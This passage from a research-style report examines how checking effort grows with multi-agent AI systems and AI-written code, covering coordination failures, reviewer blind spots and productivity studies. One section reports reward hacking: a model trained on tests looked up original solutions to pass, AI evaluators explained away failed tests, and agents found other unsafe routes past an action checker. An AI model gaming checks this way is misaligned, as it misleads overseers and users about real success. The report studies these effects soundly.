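A group four times as large had fewer active agents with one model and only slightly more with the other. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that a failure gets worse as the number of agents grows. However, each group size had its own scenarios, which may explain part of the trend. Inactive agents produce nothing to review, but an engineer has to notice that a job wasn't done, which is often harder than spotting a mistake in a finished one.

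Another failure depended on the sequence of events. In a personal-assistant environment, groups arranged a shared food order or holiday booking, and one person had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that placed the order had been sent this request in 94% to 99% of cases, but had it in view when ordering in only 47% to 67%, because messages arrived between its turns.

One agent acts before it learns what another has done, as in the earlier example of an order confirmed at an outdated price. Paliskara and colleagues added a check that blocks an order until the agent has read all its messages. When they reran cases in which groups of Opus 5 agents had failed, 73% succeeded with the check and 46% with no change. An engineer can write such a rule once for groups of any size, and a computer can apply it to every order.

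More communication between agents can also lower their success rate. In the clinic, groups of Opus 5 agents had an 81% success rate when they could not message each other, compared with 70% when they could. The agents without messaging still shared patient notes and the calendar. Removing messages also left engineers with fewer interactions to check.

### Do turns grow faster than agents?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much interaction different arrangements of agents produce. The study tested five arrangements with up to nine models on six sets of tasks, for a total of 260 combinations. Every combination had the same prompts and tools and a matched computation budget, so a team of agents couldn't do better just by using more computation.

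| Arrangement | How the agents interact | Average turns | Tasks completed | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | No other agents | 7.2 | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | They work separately, and a program joins their answers | 11.4 | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | They debate with each other | 26.1 | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | A coordinator assigns and combines the work | 27.7 | 46.3% | 4.4 |
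| Hybrid | A coordinator directs them and they also talk to each other | 44.3 | 45.2% | 5.1 |

In the last column, the figure of 17.2 for independent agents estimates how much extra work their errors caused, based on the text the agents produced. It is not a failure rate. Independent agents failed about 1.2 times the share of tasks that a single agent did, and centralised teams failed about the same share as a single agent. A central coordinator does seem to catch errors that independent agents pass on, but the benefit is much smaller than a comparison of 17.2 with 4.4 suggests.

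Kim and colleagues also looked for errors that come from coordination, such as misread messages and conflicts over who does what. They built on the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Mert Cemri and colleagues had published earlier in 2025. MAST sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups: poor specification or design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate verification. In the scaling study, the rate of coordination failures was 1.8% in centralised teams, 3.2% in decentralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams. The hybrid teams, which had the highest rate, also had the most ways to communicate, although they were no larger than some of the other teams.

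To relate interaction to team size, Kim and colleagues fitted a power law to the average number of turns, with n as the number of agents:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The formula gives about 24 turns for three agents, 69 for six and 157 for ten. It fits the averages closely, and the researchers interpret its exponent as a sign that potential communication between every pair of agents drives the growth.

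However, the averages come from different arrangements with at most four agents, so the curve reflects changes in how the agents communicate as well as in how many there are. At three agents, independent teams averaged 11.4 turns and decentralised ones 26.1, so the arrangement alone more than doubled the count. The researchers' description of the arrangements also suggests slower growth, because calls to the language model increase only in proportion to the number of agents if the number of debate rounds and the steps in each round stay fixed. The exponent of 1.724 could be right only if larger teams also need more rounds or more steps, and the fit can't separate that effect from the change in arrangement.

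In a smaller experiment, they did vary the number of agents within each arrangement, testing 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents and then fell. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, decentralised teams peaked earlier. For teams that write software, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) likewise found that computation per agent was lowest at around eight agents.

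*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the scaling study, makes the more modest claim that adding agents is unlikely to help once a single agent completes more than about 45% of a set of tasks. It describes this threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

Even an accurate law for turns wouldn't directly give the exponent for verification effort. Turns measure how much the agents interact while working. A person who checks only the final answer may spend the same time on a system of ten agents as on one. A person who reads the whole record has more to read when there are more turns, but turns vary in length and may get shorter when agents share a fixed budget. To find a fault like the outdated message, that reader also has to compare the information different agents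 had at the same moment.

### Calculating reliability from the parts

Engineers would save a lot of effort if they could calculate a system's failure rate from tests of its separate agents. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) tried this on a system that extracts each substance's hazard statements from official pages about chemicals. Three agents based on different models read the same page, and a voting program keeps each statement that at least two report.

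The method has three steps:

1. Test each agent separately on each type of input, and estimate a range for its failure rate.
2. Describe which combinations of failures make the whole system fail. The researchers use a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows how the probability of each event depends on others.
3. Weight the results by how often each type of input occurs in real use.

For the voting system, the second step gives:

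system failure rate = v + (1 − v) × p

Here v is the chance that the voting program itself fails, and p is the chance that at least two agents fail on the same page. The system fails at least as often as the voting program does, no matter how many agents vote.

The researchers ran each agent ten times on each of nine substances. All the failures occurred on substances with several hazard statements, which the researchers assumed would make up 80% of substances in real use. They also assumed that the voting program would fail once in a thousand uses.

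| | Failures on substances with several statements | Estimated failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 | 0.1% to 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 69 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from the agents | | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Vote, measured directly | 1 of 70 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

Voting protected the system from its worst agent, but it was not clearly better than using GPT-5-mini alone. The overlap between the calculated and measured ranges is encouraging, but nine substances are too few for a strong test.

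In the one failed vote, a call to Gemini was lost because of a server error, so only two agents voted and both had to agree. When one of them left out a statement, the system lost it. The calculation didn't cover this case because nobody had described what happens when an agent is missing, so the method missed the only interaction fault that occurred.

Tunctürk and colleagues always used three agents, so they didn't measure how the effort their method requires grows with the number of agents. Testing effort grows linearly, since each additional agent takes another 90 calls. Describing the combinations could be harder, because ten agents that can each work or fail have 1,024 joint outcomes. If some agents share causes of failure, engineers can't get the probabilities of those outcomes by testing each agent separately. The researchers avoid this by using one number for the share of failures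 with a common cause, which keeps the calculation small but treats every group of agents as equally likely to fail together. A component that depends on only a few others needs a much shorter description, so limiting connections also makes this method easier to apply.

### Testing the whole system

Engineers can also treat the whole system as one component and run it many times. As with StrongDM's scenarios, the number of runs they need doesn't depend on the system's size, so the exponent is zero. For example, 300 independent runs without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

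The computation for each run does grow. If the scaling study's formula held for ten agents, 300 runs would take about 47,000 turns, compared with about 2,200 for a single agent. For this kind of testing, computation would grow with the same exponent as turns, which could be as high as 1.7. Human effort would grow much less if a program could judge the results, as it can in a booking system where the calendar shows who has an appointment.

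The number of tokens needed to run the agents is already a serious limit on testing. Paliskara and colleagues report that running a group of Opus 5 agents once through each of 74 scenarios takes about 3.4 billion tokens, so their usual 20 repetitions would take 68 billion. They warn that token use can grow quickly with the number of agents that communicate, but don't give a rate. Counting tokens for the groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents in their budget scenarios would be a useful first measurement.

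A larger system may also need more varied test scenarios, because 300 successful runs provide little evidence about conditions that never occurred in them. In Vaid's networks, cheating reached 30% of agents on one programming problem, while all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second. A company that tested its network of 256 agents only on the second problem would have concluded that the network was safe.

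## Whether machines can do the checking

Computers could take over the extra checking as a system grows, so human effort would grow more slowly than the system or not at all. This would work only if automated checks found most faults without raising too many false alarms, and kept doing so on larger systems.

### How many bugs AI reviewers find

In a "lights-off" software factory, AI both writes and reviews the code, with little or no human supervision. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI reviewers are good enough for this, using 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each contained a bug that people had confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers had caught about half of these bugs before merging the change. The AI reviewers could explore the project as it stood at the time, but nobody told them there was a bug to find. They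 ranked their findings by severity.

The best reviewer, based on Claude Opus 5, listed the known bug among its first five findings in 71.9% of cases. Each pull request took about ten minutes and cost about $3 to review. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, listed the bug in 47.7% of cases. Newer models probably find more.

Reviewers were less likely to find bugs in larger changes and in changes that mixed several kinds of files. But the size of the whole codebase had no significant effect once the researchers adjusted for other factors. This supports COCOMO II's assumption that a change of a given size takes the same effort in a large codebase as in a small one, and therefore the view that verification effort stays proportional to the work.

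The result may not hold for much larger systems. On 800 pull requests from two private codebases at one company, the reviewers' performance fell by up to 25.5%. These codebases averaged more than 100,000 source files, compared with about 3,000 in the open-source projects. Only 23% of their bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects, so reviewers more often needed to understand the rest of the system. That difference explained only a fifth of the drop in performance. The models had never seen the private code in training, which may also have made it harder to review. Yang and colleagues conclude that lights-off operation is justified only for narrow changes with minor consequences.

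*CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) measured how review tools perform in everyday use on GitHub. Most of its authors work for Martian, which maintains the benchmark, and two work for companies whose tools it ranks. For changes of up to 50 lines, the tools had pointed out 59.9% of the problems that developers fixed after the review (recall), and developers acted on 66.9% of the tools' suggestions (precision). For changes of at least 1,000 lines, recall fell to 26.0% and precision to 56.7%. The decline was similar for all the tools.

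A team could respond by splitting a 1,000-line change into twenty changes of 50 lines. If the tools reviewed each one with the recall typical of small changes, they would flag more than twice as many problems, and the number of reviews would grow only in proportion to the code. But a fault in how two parts interact may not show in either part alone, unless the parts have contracts that rule it out. Small changes may also be easier to review for reasons other than their length.

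Code changes seem to be getting larger. The software publication LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, and 67% said pull requests had grown, according to VentureBeat (Kerner, 2026). CodeRabbit, which sells an AI review tool, sponsored the survey.

### False alarms

Yang and colleagues didn't measure false alarms. Each pull request had one known bug, and the reviewer's other findings could have been right, wrong or trivial. The best reviewer listed about six findings per pull request. At that rate, the team with twenty agents and 160 pull requests a week would receive about 1,000 findings, and spending two minutes on each would take 33 of its 40 hours. Most teams seem to check such findings by hand. In the LeadDev survey, 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. If a person reads every finding and the number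 of findings grows with the amount of code, AI review can lower the coefficient a but leaves b close to 1.

For the median tool in Zhang and colleagues' data, developers acted on 63% of suggestions. Developers may ignore a correct suggestion because they already know about the problem or consider it unimportant. But experts who judged 150 of the tools' comments found that only 61% identified real problems.

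Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, argue that irrelevant comments lead developers to abandon changes. In a data set of pull requests by coding agents, developers merged 45.2% of the 281 that only automated tools had commented on and 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. Of the 98 that developers closed without merging after review by tools alone, 60.2% had mostly irrelevant comments, meaning that at most 30% of the comments mentioned serious matters such as crashes or security holes.

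This is weak evidence about accuracy. A reviewer that correctly exposes bad code should lower the merge rate, and people may have chosen to review the more promising changes. The researchers also identified relevant comments mainly by keywords and didn't calculate the same share for merged pull requests, where comments may have been just as irrelevant.

Whether a checker is useful can depend on its false-alarm rate. *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (Rajan, 2025) describes a system of four checkers that search code for patterns associated with incorrect logic, poor security, slow performance and bad style. On 99 samples of code, the system caught 76.1% of the faulty ones but also flagged 50% of the sound ones. Because 71 of the samples were faulty, its overall accuracy of 68.7% was lower than the 71.7% it would have achieved by flagging everything. False alarms are a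 bigger problem in practice because real changes are usually sound. Among 1,000 changes of which 50 are faulty, a system with these rates would flag 38 faulty changes and 475 sound ones.

The paper presents these results as a success, partly because the four checkers together were 39.7 percentage points more accurate than the average single checker on 29 of the samples. But the correctness checker alone scored 75.9% on those samples, higher than the 72.4% for all four together. The paper's current version re-evaluates the four-part system and concludes that it performs no better than chance, while a single language model acting as a judge does well. It also finds that giving one model several specialist roles adds little, because the specialists largely duplicate each other.

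### When reviewers share blind spots

Adding reviewers helps only if they miss different faults. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, 4% of faults get past both (0.2 × 0.2). If they miss exactly the same faults, 20% get past both, and the second reviewer adds nothing. Between these extremes, the share that both miss is 0.04 + 0.16r, where r is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.5 gives 12%.

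The difference grows as a team adds reviewers. The last column of this table assumes that every reviewer misses the same 10% of faults and independently misses one in nine of the rest, so each reviewer still misses 20% of all faults.

| Reviewers | Faults that all of them miss, if misses are independent | Faults that all of them miss, if 10% are invisible to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
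| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 10.01% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10% |

Two independent AI reviewers would leave about 4 faults in a system that started with 100. If a system ten times as large started with 1,000 faults, four such reviewers would leave about 2. Twice as many reviewers would each read ten times as much code, so computation would rise twentyfold, which gives an exponent b of about 1.3. Human effort wouldn't have to rise. But if every AI reviewer misses the same 10% of faults, at least 100 will remain in the larger system however much computation the team uses. People would have to find those faults, ten times as many as in the smaller system.

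The benchmark by Yang and colleagues suggests that AI reviewers' misses are far from independent. A single review by GPT-5.6 Sol missed 34% of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 51% of the bugs that people had missed. If five such reviews were independent, all five would miss only 0.5% and 3.5%, respectively. When an agent combined five reviews into one, the combined review still missed 30% and 46%, at more than five times the cost. Some of the gap may come from the combining agent, which could have dropped a correct finding or ranked it too low to count.

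Using different models didn't help either. A combined review from three models, including one from another company, missed 33% and 47%, while three reviews by the same model missed 32% and 46%. Different models can make the same mistake. In a pull request for Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both stated what the condition was meant to do. Running the code might have exposed the fault, but the reviewers spent only 8% of their turns doing so.

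Results for commercial tools are more encouraging. On a set of 50 pull requests with 136 known issues, Zhang and colleagues found only six issues that all 20 tools missed, four of which were minor style issues. Pooling the tools' findings would catch nearly every known issue, but a person would have to sort through the false alarms from all 20. The known issues also exclude any faults that both the tools and the people who compiled the set missed.

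Human and AI reviewers may miss the same bugs less often than two AI reviewers do. In Yang and colleagues' sample, people missed half the bugs and Claude Opus 5 missed 28%. If these misses were independent, both would have missed the same 14% of bugs, but both missed 18%. That figure probably understates the overlap, because the benchmark contains only bugs that somebody eventually found.

In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents nevertheless said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. The survey's sponsor has a commercial interest in this figure because it sells a review tool that is separate from the coding agent. Only 22% said their organisations track the defects that reach production, so most would have little evidence of how well self-review works.

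A second look by the same model can still be useful. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains that a checker can compare several attempts at a task and investigate where they disagree. It can also focus on one claim at a time and look up evidence for it. However, a shared blind spot can survive if no attempt questions the claim or if the available evidence can't settle it. Debate between AI systems has the same weakness when neither side notices the flaw. Blind spots are therefore a reason to give reviewers new evidence, such as the results of running the program, and not just add more reviewers.

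### Checks that lose their value

A check that works well today may stop working as agents improve. The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, makes this argument in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). Every automatic check measures a substitute for what people want. If a user asks for a faster website, for example, a test might measure how long one page takes to load. Training rewards a model whenever its work passes the check, even if it passed by a trick that nobody intended, and a more capable model can find more of these tricks. The team concludes that no fixed check can remain effective, and that developers have to keep improving their checks along with their models.

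The team wants a check that can be used on a large scale, reflects what the user wants, and resists manipulation. Most existing methods meet only two of these criteria. Tests are easy to run on a large scale and fairly hard to manipulate, but they cover only a small part of what users want. Language models used as judges also work on a large scale and can consider more of what users want, but a stronger model can learn to exploit them. Human experts are good at judging what users want and are hard to manipulate, but there aren't enough of them.

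As evidence, the Qwen Team trained a model to repair software, using tests to decide whether each repair had succeeded. The model sometimes took shortcuts, such as looking up the original developers' solution. The team then trained a version with a monitor that examined the agent's commands, network access and edits, and reduced its reward for suspicious behaviour. After each stage of training, an AI reviewer looked for new shortcuts, and the team added those that recurred to the monitor's list. The table gives average results on three benchmarks of software repair:

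| | Trained with tests only | Trained with tests and the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at the total pass rate would have preferred the first model, although it solved a third fewer problems legitimately. During its training, the total could stay high while legitimate performance fell sharply.

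This is strong evidence that training can make tests misleading when they are the only check. It is weaker evidence that checks must keep changing, because the team didn't compare its updated monitor with one left unchanged. The team also used the same monitor to shape the training and to count shortcuts, so any shortcut missing from the monitor's list would count as a legitimate success.

An agent that keeps editing until the tests pass can end up satisfying the tests instead of the user, even though a company that uses a finished model usually doesn't train it on the company's own tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures this by giving agents visible tests that cover each feature alone, then running hidden tests that combine the features. A large gap between the two results is a warning sign, though ordinary faults in how the features interact could also cause it.

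When an AI evaluator checks whole programs, somebody still has to check the evaluator. The Qwen Team tried one that reads the specification, writes its own tests and scores the result. On 104 programming tasks, it chose the best of up to four programs. With the best instructions, its choices agreed with the original test suite 67.4% of the time. Earlier versions often approved code that they had read but never run. Some repaired bugs before scoring the program, or explained away failed tests. When the team added more detailed rules to the best instructions, agreement fell to 59.6%.

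The effort of renewing checks depends on how quickly models improve, and a company would have to renew them even if its software stayed the same size. So none of this implies that verification effort grows faster than system size. If the Qwen Team is right, the main effect is recurring work that raises the coefficient a.

### Errors in formal rules

A proof is useful only if the rule it proves states the requirement correctly, and language models often make mistakes when they translate requirements from ordinary language into formal rules. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, kept the original meaning.

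Such mistakes are easy to overlook because a wrong translation can still be valid code. Suppose an agent must get confirmation before deleting a file. A faulty translation might require confirmation at some point, so the agent could delete the file first and ask later. A checker would approve that behaviour, and the user would have a proof that the agent follows the wrong rule.

The survey's main search ended in May 2026, so these figures predate Claude Opus 5, and translation has probably improved. But small error rates still matter in a large specification. If a model translated each rule correctly 90% of the time and its errors were independent, only 35% of ten-rule specifications and 0.5% of 50-rule specifications would be entirely correct. Anyone who wants to rely on the proof has to check every rule, and this work grows at least in proportion to the number of rules.

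Engineers can also have a program check each action just before an agent takes it. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which such a program blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents that carry out transactions. Yet in most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes to their goal. Dantas and colleagues call this problem the "verifier tax".

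The two percentages are compatible because one counts actions and the other counts whole tasks. If an agent attempts 20 unsafe actions during a task and the program has a 94% chance of blocking each one, it has only a 29% chance of blocking them all. Even if it does, the agent may not finish the task. Adding more action checks would let fewer unsafe actions through, but might leave more tasks unfinished.

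Dantas and colleagues rated the survey's nine main claims using GRADE, a system for judging how far a body of evidence can be trusted. Seven received the lowest rating, "very low", which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. Each of the seven rests on one or two studies in narrow fields, and the result about blocked actions comes from a single study. These figures are better evidence that the problems exist than of how common they are.

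### From finding faults to fixing them

If AI makes faults easy to find, confirming and repairing them can become the new bottleneck. Suppose an AI tool reports 5,000 possible security flaws to the maintainers of an open-source program. If each report takes an hour on average, dealing with all of them will take 125 working weeks of 40 hours.

Maintainers would spend some of that time on false alarms. If only 61% of the reports identified real problems, as experts found for the review tools' comments, maintainers would have to investigate and dismiss the other 1,950 or so.

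AI can also write many of the repairs. Maintainers would then have to check that each repair removes the flaw without breaking anything else, which would use up part of the effort saved on finding flaws.

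## What productivity studies show about review

Most companies still rely partly on people to review code, and by 2026 researchers had enough records to see how reviewers coped as AI wrote more of the code. Three large studies from that year cover, respectively, one company, several hundred firms and more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. None was designed to estimate the scaling exponent b, but their figures allow some rough calculations.

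### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company, and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer gave its engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they merged each month by using AI. The company set no limit on spending for AI coding tools, so the researchers regard its results as an upper bound for the industry, not an average.

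The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so splitting work into smaller pieces doesn't explain the increase. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of it.

AI may not have caused all of the increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. This removes the effect of anything that affected the whole company at once, such as the target. The remaining increase was about 1.46 times at the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026. The rest of the growth occurred across all developers at once in early 2026. Better models could have caused it, but so could something unrelated to AI, so the researchers estimate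 that AI increased output by between about 1.5 and 2.09 times.

The total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times, partly because more developers were active. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The company coped mainly by giving more of the work to AI reviewers:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
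| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of close attention to give, and most of the extra pull requests did not get it.

A scaling law fitted to these figures would be badly misleading, because b can be estimated only if the standard of checking stays the same. The number of pull requests with a written human comment rose only about 1.7 times while the total rose 3.1 times, which gives a b of less than 0.5. But human effort grew slowly because the company accepted less human checking of each change, so the low b is not good evidence that checking grows more slowly than the code.

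Whether the standard fell depends on how well the AI reviewers made up for reduced human review. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures are too incomplete to show that automation kept human effort down without a loss of assurance. Reverts capture only faults that somebody notices and chooses to undo, and they miss outages and code that is hard to maintain. He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

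The study also compared pull requests the company had labelled as AI-written with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. These increases apply to a change of any given size, so they raise the coefficient a.

### Did reviewers become more lenient or stricter?

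Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, found a similar loosening of review among 669 developers in 103 code repositories. After developers began working with agents, reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But the same happened among 228 developers in repositories where no agents were active, so Awan attributes it to wider changes in software development. AI could still be part of those changes, because developers can use AI tools that leave no trace in a repository.

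Awan also found that testing improved a little after agents arrived and that pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer. Some of the checking effort may therefore have moved from reviewers to authors, and a study that measured only review would not count it.

Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* that reviewers became stricter after firms adopted coding agents. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The study compared firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, using records from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The August version of the paper covers 718 firms.

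Chen and Stratton revised the paper in November, with five more months of data and a sample of 655 firms. The new version finds 38.6% more comments per change and no significant change in bug reports per developer, according to Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026). Although 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, people still did most of the reviewing. Days earlier, Woodruff had argued that most teams respond to large amounts of AI-written code by approving it without much thought, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper.

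The studies may disagree because they looked at different kinds of organisation. Woodruff suggests that firms that pay to have their engineering work analysed are probably more disciplined than most. The company that He and colleagues studied had a public target for merged pull requests, which gave everyone a reason to approve them quickly.

Many companies may not have a stable review standard. Kerner reports that only 14% of respondents to the LeadDev survey said their organisations had clearly defined and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

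### A rough exponent for review labour

The November version of Chen and Stratton's paper comes closest to giving the figures needed for an estimate. By Woodruff's account, adopting agents raised review labour by an estimated 43.4%, pull requests by 35.7% and lines of code by 44%. The exponent depends on which of the last two counts as size:

b against pull requests = ln(1.434) / ln(1.357) ≈ 1.18

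b against lines of code = ln(1.434) / ln(1.44) ≈ 0.99

The average pull request became about 6% longer and took about 6% more labour to review, so the labour per line hardly changed. The first result suggests that review effort grows faster than the work, and the second that it grows in proportion, but both describe these same facts.

Neither figure is precise, because the increases are small enough for modest errors to matter. If review labour had really risen by 36%, b against pull requests would be 1.0, and if it had risen by 50%, b would be 1.3. The August version of the paper reported smaller increases in output, 23% for pull requests and 30% for lines of code, so the results are also sensitive to the period and the firms in the sample.

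The work changed too. Woodruff says that in Chen and Stratton's model, AI-written code is of lower quality, so each line would take longer to check even in a small system. If reviewers also became stricter, part of the 43.4% reflects a higher standard. AI review tools could have had the opposite effect by taking over some of the checking. A value of b close to 1 could therefore be the result of several larger changes that cancelled out.

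A more basic problem is that both calculations measure how review labour responds to the number of new changes, and a firm that makes a third more changes each month doesn't have a system a third larger. The claim that verification effort grows faster than complexity is mainly about what happens as the system itself grows. The company that He and colleagues studied expanded its code from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million between 2024 and 2026, but it also changed its tools and its way of reviewing over those years, which makes it impossible to isolate the effect of size in its records. A better test would compare similar changes by the same authors, in the same month, across small and large repositories.

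The figures more clearly support the claim that checking takes up a larger share of the working day. Woodruff reports that coding labour fell by an estimated 22.7% as review labour rose. A team that used to spend 80 hours coding and 20 reviewing would now spend about 62 and 29, raising review from 20% to 32% of the total.

### Why delays can grow faster than effort

Many complaints about review concern how long it takes to get a change approved. Woodruff reports that the time from submitting a pull request to approval rose by 56.1% after firms adopted agents. Nobody is reviewing the change for most of that time, so counting it all as effort would be misleading. The total across all pull requests would have more than doubled, and b would be about 2.5, which would look like severe superlinear growth.

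The simplest model of a queue shows how this happens. It has one reviewer who takes changes one at a time. The changes arrive at random and vary in how long they take to review. The average time from arrival to approval is then:

time in system = review time / (1 − utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the reviewer's available time that reviews take up. At 60%, a change that needs half an hour of review spends an average of 75 minutes in the system, because it often has to wait behind others. The table shows what happens when 35.7% more changes arrive, each of which still takes half an hour on average:

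| Utilisation before | Time in system before | Utilisation after | Time in system after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 43 minutes | 41% | 51 minutes | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 60 minutes | 68% | 93 minutes | 1.6 times |
| 60% | 75 minutes | 81% | 161 minutes | 2.2 times |
| 70% | 100 minutes | 95% | 10 hours | 6 times |
| 75% | 120 minutes | over 100% | Grows without limit | |

The reviewer's total effort rises by 35.7% in every row except the last, where the reviewer doesn't have enough hours for the increase. Effort is therefore exactly proportional to the number of changes (b = 1), yet the delay can more than double. Delay is a better indicator of how busy the reviewers already were than of how hard the code is to check.

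A small increase in effort per change also has a large effect when reviewers are busy. If each review took 6% longer as well, as Woodruff's figures suggest, a reviewer who started out busy 60% of the time would end up busy 86% of the time, and the delay would triple.

A reviewer who started at 50% would see delays rise by 56%, almost exactly the increase Woodruff reports. The match is probably a coincidence, because real teams are more complicated. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, as the model would predict, but the review itself also took 58.5% longer. Some of that is extra work, and some may be more waiting, since each requested revision has to wait for the author and then for the reviewer.

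Real teams have more than one reviewer, which shortens queues if anyone can take the next change, but in practice few people can. In the November data, someone already familiar with the code did 82.8% of the reviews. A company may therefore have plenty of reviewers and still have a long queue for a part of the system that only two people understand. Hiring shortens that queue only after the new people learn that part.

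Queues like this seem to be common. *What are code reviews even for*, a newsletter from DX, a company that measures developer productivity, reports that changes per developer at Meta rose by 51% in a year and lines per change by 106%. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling, and some large groups had thousands of reviews pending. In the LeadDev survey, 45% of respondents called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, although the survey's sponsor sells a tool meant to relieve it.

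The same arithmetic makes partial automation more valuable than it may seem. If the reviewer at 81% utilisation could safely leave a quarter of the changes to a machine, utilisation would fall to about 61% and the average delay would halve. Human effort would still grow in proportion to the remaining changes, so b would stay at 1. Teams that report a dramatic improvement after adopting an AI reviewer may have seen only this effect.

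### Does added complexity slow later work?

If AI makes a codebase harder to understand, every later change takes more effort to write and check, and an early gain in speed could turn into a loss. The best-known evidence that AI can slow developers is a randomised trial published in 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. The trial tested the tools of early 2025, so it is now mainly of historical interest. It also did not measure whether earlier AI-written code had made the projects harder to work on.

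METR's later study, *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), used a month of Claude Code sessions by seven METR technical staff. A language model estimated how long an experienced software engineer would have taken to do each task without AI. METR warns that this method probably overstates the benefit, because the records leave out tasks that people chose to do without AI, and because staff usually work in their own specialties, where they would be faster than a typical engineer. METR had also checked the language model's estimates against only 34 tasks with known times. The result is not directly comparable with the 19% slowdown, because the two measure different things.

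AI seems to raise output less in older codebases. At the company He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised a developer's output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older ones, the increase was about 12% and not statistically significant. The researchers note that this fits the slowdown METR found in mature open-source projects. Old code may take more effort for both people and AI to understand, which would support the view that effort rises with complexity. But the newer repositories also used more modern technology, and the study couldn't fully separate the two explanations.

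He and some of the same colleagues had earlier studied open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, and found that it increased development speed in the short term and code complexity in the long term. Greater complexity would be expected to slow later work, but the other research they cite is mixed. One study found that AI-assisted programming added to the maintenance burden of experienced developers and made them less productive. In a controlled experiment, however, developers who extended code written with AI had no more trouble than those who extended code written without it.

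The records of the company with the doubling target show no slowdown by April 2026, but the company was using far more AI each month, which could have hidden one. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer to $856, about 20 times as much, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times, so spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. Developers may have been giving agents larger tasks, or more of the writing and checking, or the agents may have needed more computation to make each change in a more complicated codebase. The spending records don't separate these explanations. To find out whether growing complexity was making changes take more work, a company would have to track the computation and human time used for similar changes.

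### From code written to software shipped

Reviewing is one of several steps between writing code and releasing it to users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the gain from AI remains after each step. They combined public GitHub activity with Microsoft's records of AI use for more than 100,000 developers. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI in the same year may have been using it privately.

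The effects shrank steadily with each step. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that complete tasks on their own.

| Measure of output | Increase after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files edited | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
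| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

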